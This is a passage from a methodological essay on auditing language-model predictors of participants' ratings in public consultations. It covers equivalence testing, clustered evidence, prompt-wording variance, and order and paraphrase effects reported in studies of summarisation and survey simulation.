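An equivalence test requires evidence of stability instead of assuming it. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\delta$ in advance and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a mean shift of $\delta$ or more and one to reject a mean shift of $-\delta$ or less. The auditor can conclude that the shift lies within the tolerance only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

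*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether two audio systems were equivalent, using subjective ratings on a five-point scale. The mean difference was 0.115 points with a standard error of 0.069, which gives a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The systems passed as equivalent because this interval was within the tolerance of 0.25 points, but they would have failed with a tolerance of 0.2.

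A statistically significant difference can still be small enough to pass. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and found significant differences for four models. The largest was 4.8 percentage points, well within the 10-point tolerance.

The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because the verdict depends on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of model designs, five of ten pairs were equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a tolerance at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known, and rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

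A sensible tolerance is smaller than any shift that would worry the organisers, which depends partly on how shifts affect the final slate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a tolerance of 5 percentage points although 5 points was also its threshold for a real effect, and acknowledges that its equivalence result is compatible with an effect of that size. If nobody can agree on a tolerance, the auditor can report the tightest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does:

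$$\delta_{\min} = |\bar{d}| + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean shift and SE its standard error. For a mean shift of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, this comes to 0.63, which few organisers would accept.

The tolerance for a mean should also be much stricter than the tolerance for one prediction, because a difference of 0.5 may be noise in a single rating, but an average shift of 0.5 means the group as a whole has moved. Opposite shifts cancel in the mean, so individual predictions can still change substantially when the mean signed shift passes. The auditor therefore needs a second criterion, such as an upper confidence limit on the standard deviation due to ordering or on the excess of flips over the baseline.

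### Pairs, clusters and false alarms

A test is far more sensitive when it compares each prediction with the one made for the same participant and statement before the change. Suppose predicted ratings for a statement vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5. Comparing 100 people's original predictions with another 100 people's changed ones gives a standard error of 0.21. Using the same 100 people in both runs reduces it to 0.05, given the variances from the ordering example.

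Pairing needs no extra queries, but it requires records that link each item across the two runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* had outcomes for 5,000 items but tested only three run-level averages, because its records did not link items across conditions.

The auditor also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. To have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.1 when the true mean shift is zero, an auditor in the ordering example would need about 220 independent differences. A consultation with 100 participants and five statements supplies 500, which sounds like plenty. But someone whose submission is ambiguous may shift on all five statements. If the shifts within a participant have a correlation of 0.4, the 500 differences carry as much information as

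$$\frac{500}{1 + (5-1) \times 0.4} \approx 192$$

independent ones, and the sample is slightly too small. A clustered bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole participants, each with all their statements, and recalculating the mean shift each time. Statements form clusters as well, since a vague one may shift for everybody. With only five statements, the auditor can draw conclusions about those five but hardly about statements in general.

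Responses to the same wording form a cluster that is easier to overlook. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* tested this with simulated shoppers, who responded to 50 paraphrases of one message about buying sneakers. It compared one set of these paraphrases with another, so any preference detected between the sets was a false alarm. With 50 personas, the sign test, a standard test that treats each persona as independent, gave a false alarm in more than half of the trials for most models, when the rate should be 5%. A given paraphrase tends to push many personas the same way, so 50 personas do not provide 50 independent pieces of evidence.

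An auditor can average over personas first and treat each paraphrase as one observation. A permutation test then randomly flips the signs of these averages many times and checks how often the result is as extreme as the observed one. With 50 personas, the test's false alarm rate stayed between 2% and 8% for every model that gave varied answers.

Suppose an auditor tests a label swap under several wordings of the prompt's fixed instruction. A wording can move all participants' predictions together, so each one contributes only a single average shift to the test. With five wordings, there are only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six wordings. Paraphrasing each participant's own text separately should produce less of this shared movement because the texts differ. Giving everyone the same new order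 of examples could bring it back, but drawing a separate order for each participant avoids that.

For a fixed number of queries, testing more wordings is usually better than repeating each wording more often. In one comparison from *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model answered as 50 personas. The test detected the difference between messages about sneakers and boots every time with 20 paraphrases and five repeats of each, but 49% of the time with five paraphrases and 20 repeats of each.

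An audit can easily run 60 tests, for example by applying four input changes to five statements for each of three groups. If the predictor is stable and each test uses a 5% significance level, the audit will produce three false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

*NOLLI* uses Holm's correction, as do Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. With 60 tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Equivalence tests can produce false passes, so an organiser who runs 60 of them and advertises the ones that passed also needs a correction. No correction is needed if the organiser calls the predictor stable only when all 60 pass, because each additional test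 is another chance to fail.

### Many defensible prompts

The organisers of a consultation use one prompt, but other competent people would have written it differently. This doesn't matter if the organisers claim only that the deployed predictor is stable, because its prompt is fixed. But if they claim to know what participants would approve of, their result shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of wording.

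Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out how to divide the variance among such choices. Reduced to $N$ participants, $V$ wordings of the prompt and $R$ repeats with a single model, the variance of the average prediction is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person} \times \text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

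The third term covers wordings that affect some people more than others. Only testing more wordings shrinks the second term. If $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.02 and the organisers use one prompt, the standard error cannot fall below 0.14, however many people take part. Ignoring this limit makes large studies look more certain than they are. When Messing used language models to judge chatbot answers, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

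The share of variance due to the prompt differs a lot between tasks, so an auditor has to measure it in a pilot. It was 2.7% in Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice exam. Messing excluded one prompt because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and including it would have raised the share to 70%. The exclusion is defensible, but it shows that the estimate can depend heavily on which prompts the auditor counts as reasonable.

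In a specification curve analysis, the researcher lists every defensible combination of methodological choices, runs all of them or a large sample, and reports the whole range of results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) did this with 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, models showed reverse anchoring, no anchoring, or more anchoring than people usually show. For simulated survey respondents, *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* reanalysed a published study in 66 ways, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

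Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to political opinions in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the temperature and the number of worked examples. The grid had 2,592 cells across six models, and they used 600 specifications on three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

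The difference between simulated partisans appeared on all three items, and its direction was the same in 95% of specifications for two items and 83% for the third. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance in responses and the choice of model explained 6.5%, but on the other two items the choice of model mattered most. An auditor who had tested rewording on only one of those two items could have concluded that framing was a minor concern.

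These were simulated partisans rather than people who had written submissions, and detailed submissions may reduce the prompt's influence on the answer. But an auditor can easily adopt the design by listing the reasonable instructions, formats and models before running anything, drawing a random sample of combinations, and calculating the same group gap or flip rate for each.

On the items that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated partisan gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as those among real respondents. Averaging over more prompts cannot remove an exaggeration that most of the prompts produce, and only a comparison with human answers revealed it.

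## Does the order of submissions change the result?

An organiser has to choose two orders. One is the order of submissions when a prompt contains many people's, as a generative query may, and it can affect whom the slate represents. The other is the order of answers and rated examples within one person's submission, which can change that person's predicted ratings even when the prompt contains no one else's submission.

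Position can matter because language models use long inputs unevenly, often drawing more on the beginning and end than on the middle. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer moved to the middle of the prompt. Text just before the answer can also have too much influence, an effect known as recency. In the discriminative query by Fish and colleagues, the last rated example comes immediately before the new statement and has the same format. A model built to continue text may partly imitate that example, putting more probability on a 6 because the previous answer was a 6.

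### Speakers in the middle of a debate

The most detailed evidence on participant order comes from parliamentary debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how well summaries by five language models conveyed what each speaker had said in 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. The debates resemble a consultation because people contributed their own words, but the models produced summaries that name speakers, not a statement for them to approve.

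Ordinary measures of summary quality are poorly suited to this question. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which three people disagree about spending money on doughnuts. BERTScore, a widely used measure of similarity in meaning, gives 0.72 to a summary that swaps two speakers' opinions and 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase. The researchers therefore had a separate model extract what each summary attributed to a given speaker, then compared that extract with the original speech. On this measure, the swapped summary scores 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Three human annotators checked extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

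Each model summarised every debate in four ways. The simplest, flat summarisation, put all the speeches into one prompt. A second version added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. In the one-level hierarchical method, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal) and then combined these summaries. In the two-level method, the model also summarised all the issues together, all the positions together, and so on, before combining the results. With two transcripts of each debate, one in the original languages and one in English translation, this came to 2,000 summaries.

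To estimate the effect of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model. If $x$ runs from 0 for the start of the debate to 1 for the last speech, and $\mu$ is the expected similarity between a speech and its extract, the curve for flat summaries is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

A negative $\beta_1$ with a positive $\beta_2$ produces a dip. Additional terms let the curve differ for each method. The published coefficients imply the following values of $\mu$:

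| Model | Flat: start | Flat: middle | Flat: end | Two-level: start | Two-level: middle | Two-level: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

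In flat summaries, the two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many speakers in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that all five models represent the middle of the debate less well, but their results for GPT-5 don't support this. Its curve has no significant dip in the middle and declines only mildly from the first speaker to the last.

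The two-level method flattened the pattern in every model, but the one-level method was less reliable. For Phi-4, the coefficients imply that the one-level method raised the last speaker's score from 0.19 to 0.55 and left the middle at 0.08, so the imbalance grew. Gemma 3 shows a smaller change of the same kind. Short, uniform summaries therefore don't guarantee that a model will use them evenly, which matters for designs like that of Fish and colleagues, who also summarise each participant before the generative step.

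Asking for equal attention did not significantly change the order effect in any model. It made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, lowering the value for the middle of the debate from 0.42 to 0.28.

Cunningham and colleagues kept the speeches in their real order, so their results can't fully separate the effect of a speech's position from the effect of its content. Opening speakers in the European Parliament are often the people responsible for the report under debate, and a good summary might reasonably give them more space. But this cannot explain why, on the same debates, the Claude models favoured the start while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end, or why the two-level method changed the pattern. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the models, and measuring how much would require shuffling the speeches.

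Order effects can also hide other problems. With flat summarisation, Phi-4's summaries left out so many speakers because of their position in the input that no difference between political groups was detectable. Once the hierarchical methods reduced the order effect, the summaries turned out to represent left-of-centre parties better than others. An auditor who fixes an order effect should therefore repeat the comparisons between groups.

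### What DeliberationBank measured

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, studied something closer to a public consultation. They collected 3,000 written opinions from US participants, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and health insurance. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a model-written summary of other people's opinions. These participants judged how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The opinions and ratings make up the DeliberationBank dataset.

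Zhu and colleagues used 3,600 of the 4,500 annotations to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns four scores between 0 and 1. It is effectively a preference predictor, although its only information about the person is one short opinion. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Each model summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time and produced three summaries of each set.

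Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among their findings, but they describe no experiment that varies the order. Their analysis covers the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the size of the model, so it doesn't show whether reordering the same opinions changes the summary.

The dataset would suit such a test. Unlike speakers in a parliament, participants recruited online have no obvious reason to appear in a meaningful order, so a submission's position is less likely to be related to its content. But DeliberationJudge is a noisy way to score the results. Its representativeness scores correlated at 0.50 with human ratings on the test set, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings.

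The finding on minority opinions has better support. For two of the questions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. All the summarisers they compared represented these self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and by about 0.02 on how AI has changed people's lives. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, draw on this finding in *Position* when they warn that model-written summaries often under-represent minority views.

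DeliberationBank's scores might barely drop even if summarisers neglect the middle of a list of opinions, because an opinion can score well when somebody else expressed the same view. If a model overlooks one critic of tipping in the middle of the list, the summary will probably still contain the criticism, since dozens of others made it. In the parliamentary study, by contrast, a speaker scores well only if the summary credits that speaker.

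Rare views have no such protection. Suppose the opinions are in random order and a model in effect uses only 100 of the 300, depending on their position. A view held by 90 people will almost certainly be among them. A view held by three people has about a 70% chance:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

For a view that only one person holds, the chance is one in three. The order of the list would then determine which rare views reach the summary, but the common views would hardly change, so most participants' scores would hardly change either.

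### When the average stays the same

Zhu and colleagues rank summarisers by a score averaged over all the opinions in a list. Gains and losses cancel in this average, just as they do in the mean signed shift. Suppose a new order lowers the scores of 30 people with an unusual view by 0.18 each and raises the scores of the other 270 by 0.02 each. The losses and gains both total 5.4, so the average does not change. Yet the drop of 0.18 for each of the 30 people is more than twice the largest minority gap that Zhu and colleagues found.

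Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar pattern in the parliamentary study. The average of its curve over the whole debate rises only from about 0.21 with flat summarisation to 0.22 with the two-level method, but the value for the start of the debate falls from 0.35 to 0.26 and the value for the middle rises. This comparison changes the method rather than the order, but an auditor who recorded only the average would miss this redistribution too.

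The auditor should therefore follow each participant from one order to the next. Let $p_i(\pi)$ be participant $i$'s position under order $\pi$. Their representativeness score $r_i(\pi)$ has three parts:

$$r_i(\pi) = \mu_i + g(p_i(\pi)) + \varepsilon_i(\pi)$$

The participant's usual score is $\mu_i$, which depends on their views and how common those are. The function $g$ is the advantage a position gives whoever occupies it. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i(\pi)$, includes run-to-run variation and any order effect that doesn't follow a pattern. Even if $g$ is flat, a summariser can represent different people after every reshuffle. To detect this, the auditor compares the average absolute change in participants' scores between different orders with the change between repeated runs of the same order.

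A plot of scores against position in a single order cannot separate $\mu_i$ from $g$, because each person appears in only one place. The ten reordered runs in the sample battery can separate them if the auditor plans the orders. For 100 participants, the auditor randomly assigns people to five blocks of twenty and uses five orders, so that each block occupies each fifth of the list once. Testing two statements in each order gives the ten runs. Shuffling people within each block for every run keeps the same neighbours from always appearing together. The auditor can then compare each participant's score from the middle of the list with their score from the beginning.

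However, all 100 scores from one run depend on the same generated statement, so ten runs provide closer to ten independent observations than 1,000. Ten runs can detect a large advantage for early participants but could easily miss a small one.

### Newer models and other languages

Where information appears in a long input affects newer models less, at least when the task is to find a fact. Li and colleagues gave eight models questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

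| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did better with the document at the beginning or the end, but the gap was small for GPT-5.2. Across all eight models, the gap averaged 3.1 percentage points in English and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4 had its largest gap in Arabic, where GPT-5.2 had its smallest.

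If participants in a consultation write in several languages, the auditor should therefore repeat the reordering test in each one. The difference between languages can be much larger than in these figures. When Li and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions instead of moving a document, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

Small gaps between the best and worst positions can arise by chance, because the gap is above zero whenever results vary between positions. If moving the document changed the outcome for a tenth of 500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the expected gap across five positions would be about 2.3 points even though no position had an advantage. GPT-5.2's gap averaged 2.2 points over the four languages, so it may be only noise.

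By the same calculation, average accuracy would be nearly flat even though one answer in ten changed with the order. Li and colleagues define insensitivity to order as stable average performance, which is reasonable for a benchmark of factual questions. But in a consultation, each changed answer could mean that the slate no longer represents one of the participants.

Results varied less with document order when models wrote out extended reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode than without. In about two thirds of them, the advantage came from reconciling contradictory documents or identifying the relevant one. Submissions to a consultation often contradict each other, so reasoning might help there too. But finding the one document that contains an answer is easier than weighing the views of 100 people, and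 nobody has shown that a model unaffected by order on the first task would also be unaffected on the second.

### The order of one person's answers

A discriminative query with a single participant has a much shorter input, and there is less worry that the model will neglect the middle than that it will imitate the examples. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who gave models five example multiple-choice questions with answers before asking a new one. They compared how much accuracy depended on the position of the correct option with and without the examples.

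The gap grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 for Qwen3-1.7B, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues suggest that the answers in the examples may have been unevenly distributed, which led some models to favour certain option letters. When the examples also showed the reasoning behind each answer, the gap was 1.0 point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.5 for Qwen3-1.7B.

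The comparison with a preference predictor is loose. Li and colleagues did not reorder the examples, so their results show that examples can shift a model towards certain answers, but not that the last example has the most influence. A shift towards frequent answers is also partly desirable in a consultation. If a participant gave four of the five statements a 6, the predictor should learn that this person rates generously, whichever rating comes last.

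An auditor can measure imitation directly by shuffling the examples and recording which rating ends up last. For participant $i$ and statement $\alpha$,

$$f_{i\alpha}(\pi) = a_{i\alpha} + b \, r_{\text{last}}(\pi) + \text{noise}$$

where $a_{i\alpha}$ absorbs everything about the person and the statement that stays the same. If the order carries no information, $b$ should be zero. With $b = 0.1$, a person's predicted rating would be 0.6 points higher with a 6 in last place than with a 0. The five shuffles per submission in the sample battery yield 2,500 predictions for 100 participants and five statements. If each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and the predictions vary as in the earlier ordering example, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.004 before any allowance for clustering. That is easily small enough.

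The effect of imitation depends on how the organiser orders the examples. If each participant's examples are in a separate random order, imitation raises the predictions for some people and lowers them for others, and most of the effect cancels in the group average. Individual predictions are still less accurate, and because the procedure by Fish and colleagues selects the twenty people with the highest predictions, chance could decide who is selected.

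A fixed order can distort the difference between groups. Suppose the most strongly pro-choice example comes last in everybody's prompt, supporters of legal abortion rated it 6, opponents rated it 0, and $b$ is 0.1. Imitation then widens the gap between supporters and opponents by 0.6 points on a new pro-choice statement, and narrows it by 0.6 points on a new anti-abortion statement, which opponents like better. Repeating the query would never reveal this, because every submission has the same order.

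Some effect of order may be justified. Randomizing the questions prevents any particular statement from tending to come last, but each participant still answered one of them last. By then they had seen more of the examples and may have settled on how to use the scale, so their last rating could be slightly more informative than their first. The auditor can test this by comparing predictions from the original order and from shuffled orders with real ratings. If the original order isn't more accurate, there is little reason to accept a prediction that depends on the order.

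The auditor should also swap whole parts of the prompt, putting the rated examples before the free text in some runs. If someone writes a nuanced paragraph but gives blunt ratings, the predictor may follow whichever comes last.

### Models that return a score

A model that gives a single score can still show order effects. Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, are trained on human judgments to score the quality of a text. They resemble preference predictors, but they estimate the approval of people in general rather than of a particular participant. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, and found position bias in free-form text and multiple-choice settings. They mostly tested reasoning and factual knowledge, where answers are right or wrong, so the bias may be larger or smaller for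 opinions.

The effect of order can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. The discriminative query by Fish and colleagues requires an immediate rating. In the multiple-choice tests by Li and colleagues, the effect of option order on DeepSeek-V4 was 8.1 points when it answered immediately and 1.5 when prompted to think step by step. For GPT-5.2 it was 3.6 points either way. Letting a predictor reason first may therefore make it less sensitive to order, but the probabilities of the seven ratings would then depend on the reasoning it had just written. Because that reasoning differs from run to run, some of the noise that the expected rating avoids would return. An auditor who compares the two formats should measure both the order effect and the run-to-run variation for each.

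Some consultations might ask the model which of two statements a participant would prefer instead of asking for a rating. The auditor can then swap the two statements and check whether the model still chooses the same one. Accuracy alone can miss an order effect. If each pair appears once in random order, a model that always chooses the statement listed first is right half the time, as is a model that chooses at random. When the statements are swapped, the first model changes its choice in every pair, while the random model changes its choice in half of them.

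The share of consistent pairs alone does not distinguish random choice from position bias. A model that picks at random is consistent in about half of the pairs, but so is one that correctly predicts the participant's preference in half of them and picks the first statement in the rest. The auditor should therefore count how many of the inconsistent pairs had the first position chosen both times and how many had the second. Random choices will split about evenly between the two, whereas a model with a position bias will mostly choose the same position.

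## Does rewording change the prediction?

An auditor can reword three parts of a discriminative query: the participant's submission, the statement to be rated, and the developer's text, which includes the instructions, the question and the answer scale. Most published experiments reword the question or the answer scale. The submission is the bigger concern for a consultation, because if its wording affects the prediction, two people with the same opinion can get different predicted ratings just by writing differently.

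It is less clear that the prediction should stay the same when the statement is reworded. Participants rate the text they are shown, and they may prefer a plain statement to a pompous one with the same content, so a small change in predicted approval could be correct. To find out whether it is, the organisers would have to ask people to rate both versions. The slate by Fish and colleagues allows a rough check without new ratings, because three of its five statements express nearly the same view. If a participant's predicted ratings for those three are far apart, the auditor should look at how the statements differ.

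### Nine models and ten changes to a survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested changes to the question and the answer scale. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life. The prompts contained no persona or information about a respondent.

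Four of the ten changes affected the answer options: reversing their order, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, and adding a plea not to refuse. Five affected the question: three kinds of typing error, synonyms and a full paraphrase. The tenth combined a paraphrase with reversed options. The middle-option change had two versions, so there were 12 conditions including the original. Each model answered each question 25 times in each condition, for a total of 167,400 interviews (9 models × 62 questions × 12 conditions × 25 repetitions).

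Rupprecht and colleagues compared the distributions of answers to the original and altered versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The table gives the percentage of the 62 questions with zero divergence under five of the changes.

| Model | Letters swapped | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Options reversed | Paraphrase and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
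| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 58 | 66 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73 | 60 | 55 | 69 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 71 | 53 | 68 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61 | 71 | 53 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 55 | 44 | 32 | 40 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 50 | 65 | 29 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing changed the answers to more questions than synonyms did in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The combined change affected Gemini 1.5 Pro the most, and the model kept its answers on only 24% of questions. Rupprecht and colleagues describe the combination as the most harmful change for every model except Phi, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, reversing the options alone was slightly worse.

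The low figures for the smallest models don't show that rewording had much effect. Suppose a model picks one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, whatever the wording. Two sets of 25 answers would have identical counts only about 12% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smallest Llama models answered identical prompts very inconsistently, but they report no comparison between two sets of answers to the original question, so their results don't show how much of the instability is run-to-run variation.

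The results for Phi, Mistral and Yi are easier to interpret because these models almost always repeated their answer when the prompt was the same, at least on the ten-point questions. Paraphrasing changed the answers of Phi and Mistral on 47% of all 62 questions, and Yi's on 71%. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain these changes.

Requiring an identical distribution is also a strict test that ignores the size of a change. A move from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale counts as much as a move from 1 to 10. Most models matched their original answers less often on longer scales, and Rupprecht and colleagues recommend shorter scales for this reason. But a one-step move matters less on a longer scale, so an auditor would learn more from the average shift in rating points.

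Paraphrasing could also affect whether a model gave a valid answer. The share of refusals and invalid answers rose from 12% to 28% for Gemini and from 6.5% to 35.5% for Yi. An auditor who analyses only valid ratings would miss this, so the audit should count missing predictions separately for each wording.

### The pull of the last option

When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the options, all nine models more often chose the option that had moved from first to last place. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, with the largest in Llama 3.1 8B. People show a similar recency effect when surveys are read aloud, but they tend to favour the first options in written surveys.

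Some of the increase came from refusals. "Don't know" was last in the original list and first in the reversed one. After the reversal, Qwen's share of refusals and invalid answers fell from 40% to 8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 19% to 2%. This fits a preference for the last option, but the effect could be smaller in a consultation whose scale has no "don't know".

To see what recency could do to an expected rating, suppose that a model puts a share $\lambda$ of its probability on whichever level comes last and divides the rest as it would without the bias. Let $\hat{u}$ be the unbiased expected rating on the scale from 0 to 6. Listing the levels from lowest to highest, and then from highest to lowest, gives

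$$f_{\text{up}} = (1-\lambda)\hat{u} + 6\lambda, \qquad f_{\text{down}} = (1-\lambda)\hat{u}$$

The two ratings differ by $6\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a rating of 4.1 becomes 4.29 with the list in one order and 3.69 in the other. An auditor can estimate $\lambda$ by reversing the list while keeping each number attached to its description.

If $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, the ranking of the predictions doesn't change, so a procedure that uses only the ranking is unaffected. But position may have more influence when a submission leaves the model uncertain. Suppose a clear supporter has an unbiased rating of 4.5 and a $\lambda$ of 0.05, while someone who wrote vaguely has a rating of 4.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.3. With the highest level listed last, their predictions are 4.58 and 4.74, so the vague writer ranks above the clear supporter.

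On scales with four or five points, adding a middle option also moved every model's average answer 0.16 to 0.53 points closer to the centre. The middle option on Fish and colleagues' scale is "well" rather than a neutral answer, because they deliberately left more room for distinctions among favourable ratings. An auditor who replaced this scale with a balanced one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would be asking a different question, so the predictions should change.

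### Newer tests of paraphrase and answer format

Rupprecht and colleagues tested models from 2024. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, tested five models, some of them newer. They generated 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work culture and education, with five paraphrases of each, and required the models to answer "yes", "no" or "neither". Each question contains the proposal to be judged, so paraphrasing the question is also fairly close to a test of rewording the statement.

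For each question, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated the share of paraphrases that received the majority answer. The average was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, between 90% and 91% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, around 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. With five paraphrases per question, a 91% average means 0.45 dissenting answers per question, so up to 45% of questions could have at least one.

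To allow for models that give nearly everything the same answer, Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated Cohen's kappa between the answers to the original questions and to their paraphrases:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A model that says yes to 93% of questions would agree with itself 87% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.31. The results were 0.67 for Claude, 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 0.31 for both Llama and GPT-3.5. The last two also gave the same answer as each other to 92.9% of prompts, as one would expect if both mostly said the same thing.

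Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the remaining differences to the paraphrases because they set the temperature to 0, but hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting. Some of the differences may also be justified, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. In one, higher education "at no cost to students" became university "without financial burden", and that burden could include rent and food. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases.

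Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, focused on the answer scale. They used 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded scales and six option orders, and four ways of labelling the options. They tested eight open-weight models (ones anyone can download), using both the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the version further trained to follow instructions.

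The base models favoured the first option, changed their answers when the labels changed, and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction training roughly halved the variance of the answers. The models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, all instruction-tuned, favoured the last option, so the direction of the position effect depends on the model and the format. An auditor should estimate the effect for the deployed model rather than assume its direction.

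When the order was random, instruction-tuned models were more consistent without explicit labels such as letters or numbers. A consultation that calculates expected ratings from digit probabilities can't easily benefit from this, because without the digits it would need another way to turn the model's output into a rating.

Unlike these three studies, *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) had models predict particular people's answers to new questions from their earlier answers, which is closer to a consultation. It tested several versions of the standing instruction to answer as a consistent respondent on 100 participants, with half of the answers known, and found only small differences. An instruction to be inconsistent did change the answers, so the models were not simply ignoring the instruction. However, the rewording was mild, because all the consistent versions began with the same sentence.

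Lunardi and colleagues also noticed no change when they varied the phrasing of their fixed prompt for exam questions, although they did not test this systematically. But a predictor that is stable under mild rewording of its instructions may still react to framing, because a frame can emphasise one side of an issue. Simulated partisans reacted this way on gun control in the study by Crainic and colleagues.

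### From the question to the participant's own words

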